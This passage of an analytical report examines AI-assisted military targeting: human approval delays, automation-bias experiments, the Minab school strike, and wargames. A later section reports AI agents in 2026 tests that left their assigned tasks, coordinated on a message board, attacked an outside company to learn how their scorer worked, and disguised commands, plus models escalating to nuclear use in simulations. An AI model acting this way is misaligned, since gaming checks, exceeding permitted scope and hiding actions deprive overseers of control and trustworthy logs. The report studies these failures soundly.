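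Staff spend much of this time on clerical work. In recent years, they have kept target lists in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send aircraft to bomb it. Late changes are also difficult, because the target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had suddenly become urgent.

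The two researchers expect software to cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. Writing the order would take only as long as people need to check and approve it. They would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed tactics to experienced staff. The software doesn't exist yet, and much of the data it would need is in individual units' files. They also warn that fast software may lead senior officers to underestimate how much time people still need for judgement. The time for review would then shrink without anyone deciding to shorten it.

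### A queue for one approver

Even a quick reviewer can cause long delays if requests arrive almost as fast as she can clear them. In an invented example, one officer handles 30 requests an hour on average, or one every two minutes. Requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, so she is sometimes idle and sometimes has several waiting. For a queue like this, the mean time from request to decision, in hours, is 1/(30 − arrivals per hour). That is 6 minutes at 20 requests an hour and 30 minutes at 28. The delay grows so much because an officer who is almost always busy rarely gets a chance to catch up.

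Suppose one request is for permission to shoot down a drone that radar has detected 5 kilometres away. At 40 metres a second, the drone will arrive in 125 seconds. The chance of a decision within t hours is 1 − e^(−(30 − arrivals per hour) × t), so with 20 requests an hour, the chance of a decision before the drone arrives is about 29 percent. The real deadline is shorter, because the interceptor also needs time to reach the drone.

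The table shows what happens if the force changes the number of approvers, the order of the requests or the way it groups them.

| Arrangement | Mean time to a decision | Decided within 125 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, 20 requests an hour | 6 min | 29% |
| One approver, 28 requests an hour | 30 min | 7% |
| Two approvers, 20 requests an hour | 2 min 15 s | 60% |
| One approver, 20 requests an hour, the 5 about drones first | 2 min 24 s for drones, 7 min 12 s for the rest | 58% of drone requests |
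| One approver, four requests combined into one, three minutes per group | 4 min | 41% |
| An approver who is always free | 2 min | 65% |

A second approver makes a large difference, as long as both officers have the authority to decide and don't give conflicting orders about the same drone. A third approver would raise the share only to 64 percent, because there is already almost no queue with two. The remaining delay is the review itself, which takes longer than 125 seconds about a third of the time in this example.

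The priority rule helps nearly as much as a second approver and needs no extra staff. This estimate assumes that only 5 of the 20 requests concern drones and that the officer drops whatever she is doing when one comes in. The other 15 take about a minute longer on average, which hardly matters for a request about a fuel depot. The rule stops helping if every request is urgent.

Combining requests saves time only if reviewing a group is much faster than reviewing its requests one by one. With four requests to a group, the average delay falls below 6 minutes only if the reviewer takes less than 4 minutes per group. She also has to be sure that the group contains no civilian aircraft.

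A raid is harder than any of these cases because the requests arrive together. If 12 drones appear at once and the officer spends two minutes on each, she decides on the last one after 24 minutes, long after all 12 have arrived. Approving the whole group with one decision might still work, and so might limits she set before the raid. She could also review faster, but with 20 randomly timed requests an hour, she would have to average 34 seconds per review to decide 95 percent of them within 125 seconds, and at that speed she might miss a bad option.

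### Deadlines from seconds to months

A ten-minute approval is much too slow for some actions and negligible for others. The table compares it with the deadlines from earlier examples.

| Situation | Time available | Ten minutes as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | 90 seconds for the planned space-based interceptor, about 5 for a ship's last-resort gun | Nearly seven times the 90 seconds |
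| Drone raid | 125 seconds in the queue example | Nearly five times |
| Network intrusion | Unknown, perhaps ten minutes or ten weeks | Between 100% and 0.01% |
| Planned air strike | 72 hours | 0.2% |
| Prepared cyber operation | Five months in the supply-road example | Less than 0.01% |

In missile defence, even a much faster approval process would have trouble keeping up. A commander with 90 seconds might have time to say yes or no if the system had already identified the missile and she was waiting at the screen, but she couldn't compare options. A drone raid leaves time for a single decision about the whole group, and sometimes for a few separate ones.

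A network defender can't tell which deadline applies. That uncertainty favours acting at once when the action is easy to undo, and having a person review it afterwards.

For planned strikes and prepared cyber operations, ten minutes is probably too low an estimate, because lawyers and other agencies may have to agree. But even a week is only about 5 percent of five months. Approval time matters more when an opportunity suddenly begins to close. If cyber operators learn at noon that the enemy will update its software at midnight, they have 12 hours to use access they spent months building. Similarly, a missile launcher that the staff planned to strike tomorrow may start to drive away tonight. The commander can save time by deciding in advance who may approve a change of plan.

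### When approval isn't what slows a force down

Advocates of option lists can also object that approval often isn't what limits a campaign's pace. During its 2026 campaign against Iran, the US military used AI to help fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days. The figure comes from a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, who heads digital and AI work at the Pentagon, and Schogol (2026) confirmed in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the statement was authentic.

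That is about 21 targets an hour. At two minutes per target, approving all 2,000 would take 67 hours, which three officers could share in shifts. At 30 minutes per target, it would take 1,000 hours, or ten or eleven officers on duty around the clock. The statement doesn't include how long anyone spent approving these strikes. But at either rate, a large headquarters could sustain even this pace with a human approving every target, provided enough officers have the authority.

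Intelligence is often scarcer than approvers. General Joseph Votel, who led American forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his command often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. A Georgia Tech analysis (2026) attributes American performance in Venezuela and Iran to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, analysing targets, coordinating operations and assessing damage. A force without that experience would gain little from removing the approver, because it would mainly strike bad targets sooner.

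Permissions also cause delay. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and can only prepare options for the commander who does. If that commander is at another headquarters, the request joins a second queue. Software can route the request to the commander immediately, but she may still be unavailable. Giving someone closer to the fighting the authority to decide might save more time than a faster planning tool, and a human would still approve.

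Munitions can also run out. Suppose an artillery battery has 48 rockets and fires two at each target, so it can attack 24 targets. It runs out after 48 minutes if each approval takes two minutes, or after four minutes if each takes ten seconds. If the next delivery is six hours away, the battery attacks 24 targets in those six hours either way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the Army's faster targeting will exhaust its artillery ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Supply officers depend on unit reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

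The objection is convincing for long campaigns and planned attacks. It doesn't apply to the drone 125 seconds from the runway, when the radar has found the target, the rules permit the shot and a loaded interceptor is ready, because approval may then be the only thing left to wait for. Speed can also matter in an attack. If the battery's 24 targets are missile launchers that will fire within ten minutes, finishing in four minutes instead of 48 saves lives, even though the battery uses the same number of rockets.

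### The missing measurement

To find out how much time approval adds, a force would have to record when the options for each request were ready, when they appeared on the approver's screen, when she opened them, when she decided, and when her order arrived. It would then run the same raid under option-list approval, preset limits and direct execution, with requests arriving both singly and in bursts. For each arrangement, it would publish the share of actions that met their deadline and the share of bad options that went through. None of the published DASH results includes this breakdown. The Air Force may already have part of the data, because its software in the July 2026 trial showed companies and operators what Henley's report calls "process execution metrics" for each run.

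## Whether commanders catch bad options

Waiting for a commander's approval is worthwhile only if the commander notices bad options, such as a strike on a school or on a target the drones can't reach. No armed force appears to have published how often its commanders do so. The available evidence comes from survey experiments, a few wargames and several fatal mistakes.

### Four ways a check fails

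Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an officer follows a wrong recommendation, such as a strike on a bus that the software has mislabeled as an army truck. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. If the top-ranked plan sends six drones to a culvert, the staff may debate whether six is enough and never ask whether to attack the convoy at all. Even officers who distrust the software can anchor on its first plan, because that plan influences which questions they ask.

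Overload makes every other weakness worse. In the earlier queue example, an officer has 34 seconds per review, which is enough time to read a label but not to check whether it is true.

An approver may also see only the data the machine used. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the software recommends striking it and the commander's screen also shows a barracks. Even a sceptical commander with an hour to spare would approve the strike, because nothing she sees contradicts the recommendation. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay that presents no data, argues that oversight is plausible when humans have their own sources of information but may be an illusion when they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

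### Experiments on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

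Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People who had classified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers about 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for people who had classified them all incorrectly.

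These figures measure reliance, which can include rightly dropping a wrong answer because of good advice. The results suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more and that skill at the task makes them rely on it less, but they don't measure what share of bad advice people catch.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring that. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and attitudes toward it.

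The researchers think military education and AI training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one, so the cadets were trusting a label. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. Calling options "vetted" can have the same effect on commanders.

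Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as failing to follow correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent. They warn that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. The count may also include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so that there was nothing to change. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it did. In that case, the 44 percent would be poor evidence of distrust. The 8 and 18 percent figures would also be too low, because someone who is already wrong can't switch to the wrong answer.

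Real commanders might do worse than the cadets because a commander with an option list sees the software's answer first, whereas every participant had to give an answer before seeing the advice. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a commander's software may be right for weeks before its first serious mistake. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. On the other hand, a commander has a staff, usually has more than ten seconds to decide, and knows that lives depend on her answer.

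### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Wargames resemble staff work more closely, but they produce anecdotes rather than rates. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first because of problems in earlier games. The players asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it.

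The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the plan had anchored the team's thinking, delayed the necessary changes and nearly made them lose the game.

The team caught the error, so the main harm was delay. In an operation with a 20-minute deadline, they would have caught it too late. No comparison group received the same bad plan from a human planner, so the game can't show whether the players deferred to the machine or would have stuck with any first draft.

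People can reject a bad option more easily than they can notice that a good one is missing. In a second exercise, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so that recommendation didn't anchor them on how aggressive to be. But neither Donovan nor the students mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor considered essential.

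### Patriot, Vincennes and Lavender

The Patriot crews who shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003 were reviewing software output under pressure. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in automatic tracking and in the electronic system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemies. British investigators found that the software had wrongly classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been targeting the crew. They also found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

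Established practice also favoured Patriot's automatic settings, so individual gullibility is at most part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish between individual and institutional causes. If the people who write a force's procedures instruct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, they are at fault, and choosing more sceptical operators won't fix the problem.

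A person checking a system's output can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the outlets that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

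The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the account of reviews lasting seconds was "likely incorrect", based on a later Washington Post investigation. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

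The remedy depends on which account is right. More time might have helped reviewers if they had only 20 seconds. But if commanders had knowingly accepted a certain rate of error, a reviewer could have spent an hour carefully applying their rules and still approved the same strikes. Outsiders would need the military's own records to find out which happened.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause, based on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans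 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources saying that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

The error began long before anyone used AI on the target. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US intelligence still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings at the school in 2018. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

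Staff at US Central Command then loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials say the need for so many left less time to finalise them. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in past conflicts, took several minutes with Maven.

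According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on AI by expecting Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If they are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure that kind of error. It is unclear why the staff expected a warning. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software may well have worked as specified while people relied on it for a check it didn't perform.

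A human check was also missing, because nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school. This was partly because planners had decided not to involve them and partly because of staff cuts. Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

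*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) points out that none of this shows that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets during the war, but that doesn't show that a language model flagged the school. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether software or people set the site's priority, or what the approvers saw on their screens.

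Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. If that was true at Minab, people approved the strike on the school.

Minab was part of the context for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held in Washington on 16 September by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The commission listed no witness from the Pentagon or Palantir.

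Minab is stronger evidence for the warning about approval than for the warning about speed. The officials blame the compressed schedule, but the database error had gone uncorrected for at least eight years, and a slower review that used only that database would probably have reached the same answer.

### A thousand options, fifty of them bad

Suppose software produces 1,000 options and 50 of them are bad. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the bad ones lets 20 through, and one who catches 10 percent lets 45 through. Reviewers also reject some good options. The table gives invented error rates for several kinds of review.

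| Review | Bad options approved | Good options rejected | Bad share of approved options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Lenient: catches 10% of bad options, rejects 2% of good ones | 45 | 19 | 4.6% |
| Random: rejects every tenth option unread | about 45 | about 95 | 5.0% |
| Strict: catches 60% of bad options, rejects 10% of good ones | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Two strict reviewers working independently, either of whom can reject | 8 | about 180 | 1.0% |

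The random reviewer, who never reads the options, catches as many bad ones as the lenient reviewer. A catch rate therefore means little without the number of good options the reviewer rejects.

Replacing the lenient reviewer with the strict one stops 25 more bad options and loses 76 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad option does more harm than about three good ones do good. When the bad options are strikes on schools and the good ones are strikes on fuel depots that will still be there tomorrow, the strict reviewer is clearly better. For a crew defending a base against missiles, rejecting a good option may let a missile through, so the lenient reviewer could save more lives.

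The table's figures also depend on a reviewer catching bad options at the same rate all day. If overload cuts the strict reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 10 percent halfway through the day, and the bad options are evenly spread, she lets 10 through in the first half and 22 or 23 in the second.

### Remedies and their evidence

Checking options against independent data is the best-supported safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to question the software's output and verify it independently. At Minab, a recent satellite image or the analyst's 2019 note could have contradicted the database. Checking takes time, so a force might reserve it for irreversible strikes and buildings with old records.

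Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can place the function in the table above without knowing how many errors it missed and how many false alarms it raised. It also can't find a mistake that appears in every record it reads.

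The evidence for showing users a system's uncertainty is mixed. The cadets responded to information about how well tested their adviser was, while the comparable civilians hardly did. But the experiment described the testing only in general terms, with no confidence level for each answer, and the cadets' response doesn't show that they would catch errors. Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a target like the school, the date someone last confirmed the building's use would be more helpful than a confidence percentage, because software can assign high confidence to an old record.

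A force could also plant false options in the list to keep reviewers alert, as airport security does by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Laboratory research suggests this might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. The military studies described here did not test whether this carries over to officers reviewing AI-generated plans.

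Planted options would also measure the catch rate, although a reliable estimate needs many of them. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, her true rate could be from about 26 to 88 percent. The system must also ensure that a planted option cannot reach a weapon if she approves it.

The drop from 20 bad approvals to 8 in the table depends on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently. If both use the same outdated database, the second may miss the same 20 options. Neither experiment tested pairs of reviewers, but the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, which suggests that a second officer who sees the first one's approval may defer to it. The second officer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer.

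A minimum review time has the weakest support. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. An officer could also wait out the required minutes without reviewing anything. A minimum makes sense for planned strikes on buildings, provided the officer has something new to check.

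Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staff think a problem through before consulting AI, and that planners see models fail in training before using them in operations. The first recommendation is hard to enforce, as their own game showed when players turned to Donovan as soon as they could. A stricter version would have the commander write down her purpose and the conditions for cancelling an attack before the software shows her any options.

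### The value of a weak check

Defenders of approval can reply that even the lenient reviewer stops five bad options out of 50, whereas direct execution without any other check stops none. If one of those five is a strike on a school, stopping it justifies a good deal of delay. Investigators can also question her about what she approved, whether or not she is legally responsible.

The first part of this reply holds as long as everyone else is as careful as before. Suppose the people who build the software and supply its data become less careful because a commander will review its output, and 60 bad options reach her instead of 50. If she catches 10 percent, 54 get through, which is more than the 50 that would get through with no reviewer and more careful colleagues. Something similar may have happened at Minab, where some staff relied on the software to detect outdated data, while the software's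 maker considered the data the government's responsibility.

The second part is weaker, because a reviewer who has only seconds, or only the database that misled the software, may have to answer for a mistake she had no way of finding. Human approval has also brought little public accountability for Minab so far. In September, nearly seven months after the strike, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

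A weak check is therefore better than none if it takes little time and nobody relies on it as a strong one. If a force measures its approvers and finds that they catch only 10 percent of bad options, it can give each approver fewer options to review and a second source of information. It can also assign more analysts to the target database in peacetime, because correcting one record removes that error from every list the software later produces.

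## Whether AI stays within its orders and whether it escalates

A commander can reject only the options she sees. When an AI system acts without asking, or takes many steps between approvals, the result also depends on whether it keeps to its task and whether its choices escalate the fighting. The best evidence on obedience comes from AI companies' own tests in 2026. Most of the evidence on escalation comes from simulated crises.

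### Agents that left their assigned task

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by having tens of thousands of AI agents try to break into practice software. The company intended the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation, which included six days at OpenAI.

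Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, then joined it anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent also disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale. An officer who relies on a log of an agent's actions therefore needs one that the agent can't alter.

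"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so at most 6 percent of the agents used the message board. But more than half of those that used it went on to attack an outside company. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 cases are not independent failures. While it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of the board's assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had taken on work that originated with that agent. METR's evidence is also incomplete, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account. In addition, the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

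The behaviour may also vary a lot between models. Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The tests also included an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

Anthropic has had similar incidents. In the misconfigured tests mentioned earlier, which it disclosed in July, three of its models breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

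The UK AI Security Institute has measured how often models attack out-of-scope targets in a fully simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, so its figure does not describe the model that customers use.

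In September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so its decision is fairly good evidence that the problem is real.

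### How far the incidents apply to military systems

Unlike most military work, these tests required the agents to hack, and the agents could gain from cheating because a program scored them. A force would normally give an agent a narrower job and fewer permissions. The incidents are also of little relevance to software that only recognises trucks or steers a missile, because such software can be badly wrong but can't look for a different way to reach its goal.

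However, some of the conditions that led to the incidents are common in war. Commanders sometimes give orders that nobody can carry out, such as stopping a convoy that is already out of range, and military network administrators make configuration errors too. A military agent may also hold real passwords and control real weapons, and an enemy will try to make it misbehave, which nobody was trying to do to OpenAI's agents.

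Nobody has published how often current models exceed their orders on ordinary military tasks, and the 29.2 percent figure doesn't measure that rate. But the incidents show that telling an agent its limits is not enough to keep it within them, which supports Oktenli's argument for checking permission outside the model.

### Wrong targets, decoys and jamming

A system that stays within its orders can still attack the wrong target. Suppose recognition software correctly flags 95 percent of army trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian trucks. In a district with 10 army trucks and 200 civilian trucks, it will flag on average 9.5 army trucks and 10 civilian ones. If the system attacked every truck it flagged, more than half its attacks would hit civilians, although its maker could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. With only 10 civilian trucks in the district, 5 percent of its attacks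 would hit civilians. Testing the software on an empty training range is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform near a town.

The software's mistakes may also go unnoticed. Annett and Giordano warn that when the same systems choose targets and assess the results, commanders infer outcomes instead of observing them. If the software has labelled a bus as an army truck, it may record the burning bus as one army truck destroyed. Annett and Giordano present no data for this argument, but in a similar failure, the Minab school stayed on a target list because nobody had checked the database against the place itself.

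An enemy will try to cause such errors. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers trained a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it for several days. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, one disguised himself as a fir tree, and two moved under a cardboard box, which a human sentry would probably have investigated.

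People fall for decoys as well. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of their HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Human review helps most against tricks that exploit a quirk in the software, and less against decoys that also look real to a person.

Jamming can cause a drone to carry out its orders in the wrong place. Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone estimates its position with an error of 2 percent of the distance flown. After five kilometres, the drone and its permitted search area could both be off by 100 metres, and the area may now include the first row of houses in a village. An enemy that sends false navigation signals instead of noise can choose the direction of the error.

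False data can also come from public sources. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea, but webcams showed both ships tied up in Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. An analyst could discover that the tracks were false by checking the webcams online, which a coastal battery that relied on tracking data alone could not do.

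### Cyber effects outside the target

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The same attack cut the remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Human planners ran this operation, and they either didn't know about the turbines or didn't care. An AI agent whose goal was to disable as many modems as possible would have counted the German ones as successes. Human approval prevents this kind of damage only if someone has mapped what else depends on the network and the approver wants to spare it.

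A tool's designers can build limits into the code. In 2010 the security company Symantec counted around 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, but the sabotage code ran only where it found a specific arrangement of industrial equipment. That precision required detailed knowledge of the target. An agent that assembles a tool within minutes may not have such knowledge, and its code may not have been tested to check that it stops where it should. Stuxnet's limits also didn't stop it from spreading, and outsiders discovered it because it spread.

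### One flaw in a hundred copies

Suppose a hundred soldiers each guard a checkpoint, and on one night an ambulance with unfamiliar markings arrives at every checkpoint. If each soldier has an independent 1 percent chance of firing on it by mistake, the average is one mistake that night. The chance of no mistakes is 37 percent, and the chance of ten is close to zero.

Now suppose a hundred copies of the same software guard the checkpoints, with a 1 percent chance each night that the markings trigger a flaw they all share. The average is still one mistake a night, but on 99 nights out of 100 nothing happens, and on the remaining night the software fires on all hundred ambulances. The commander would learn very little about that night from three months of trouble-free operation. Soldiers might also hear about the first mistake on the radio and hold their fire, while the copies would continue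 until someone intervened.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal a flaw that affects every run. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare this to a butcher who rests his thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. They conclude that testers have to compare a model with something outside it.

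A shared flaw is also more useful to an enemy, since a decoy that works against one copy will probably work against the rest. But engineers who find the flaw can correct every copy at once, which no army can do with its soldiers.

### The 2024 wargames

Even a system that makes no factual errors may choose too much force. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five language models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one starting after an invasion and one starting after a cyberattack.

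The researchers scored each action by severity. A peaceful step counted −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Some models' scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern that the researchers could predict.

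Nuclear attacks were rare among models with safety training. They made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version without that training, used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, under which one nuclear attack cancels out 30 peaceful steps. Rivera and colleagues also gave some nations conflicting goals and present the work as a proof of concept.

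*Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences Between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half the actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive.

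How aggressive the models were and how many actions they chose depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or state the team's decision directly. The models also failed to reflect individual players' backgrounds and preferences. A commander who asks a language model what a cautious admiral would do may therefore get much the same answer as she would for a reckless one.

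### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

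At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the models threatened strategic nuclear attack. They never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it had a deadline. On an escalation scale that ended at 1,000, its median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the scenarios' effect. But a commander who asks for options "before 22:50" also sets a deadline, so a model that gives moderate advice in an unhurried test may give different advice when time is short.

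Payne also built accidents into the game. Sometimes the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated.

The rules of the game explain part of this behaviour. The side that used more force in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths counted against a player only through the loss of military strength, and making concessions would usually have been a poor strategy. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish every finding and that new models may behave differently.

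### Explanations for the escalation

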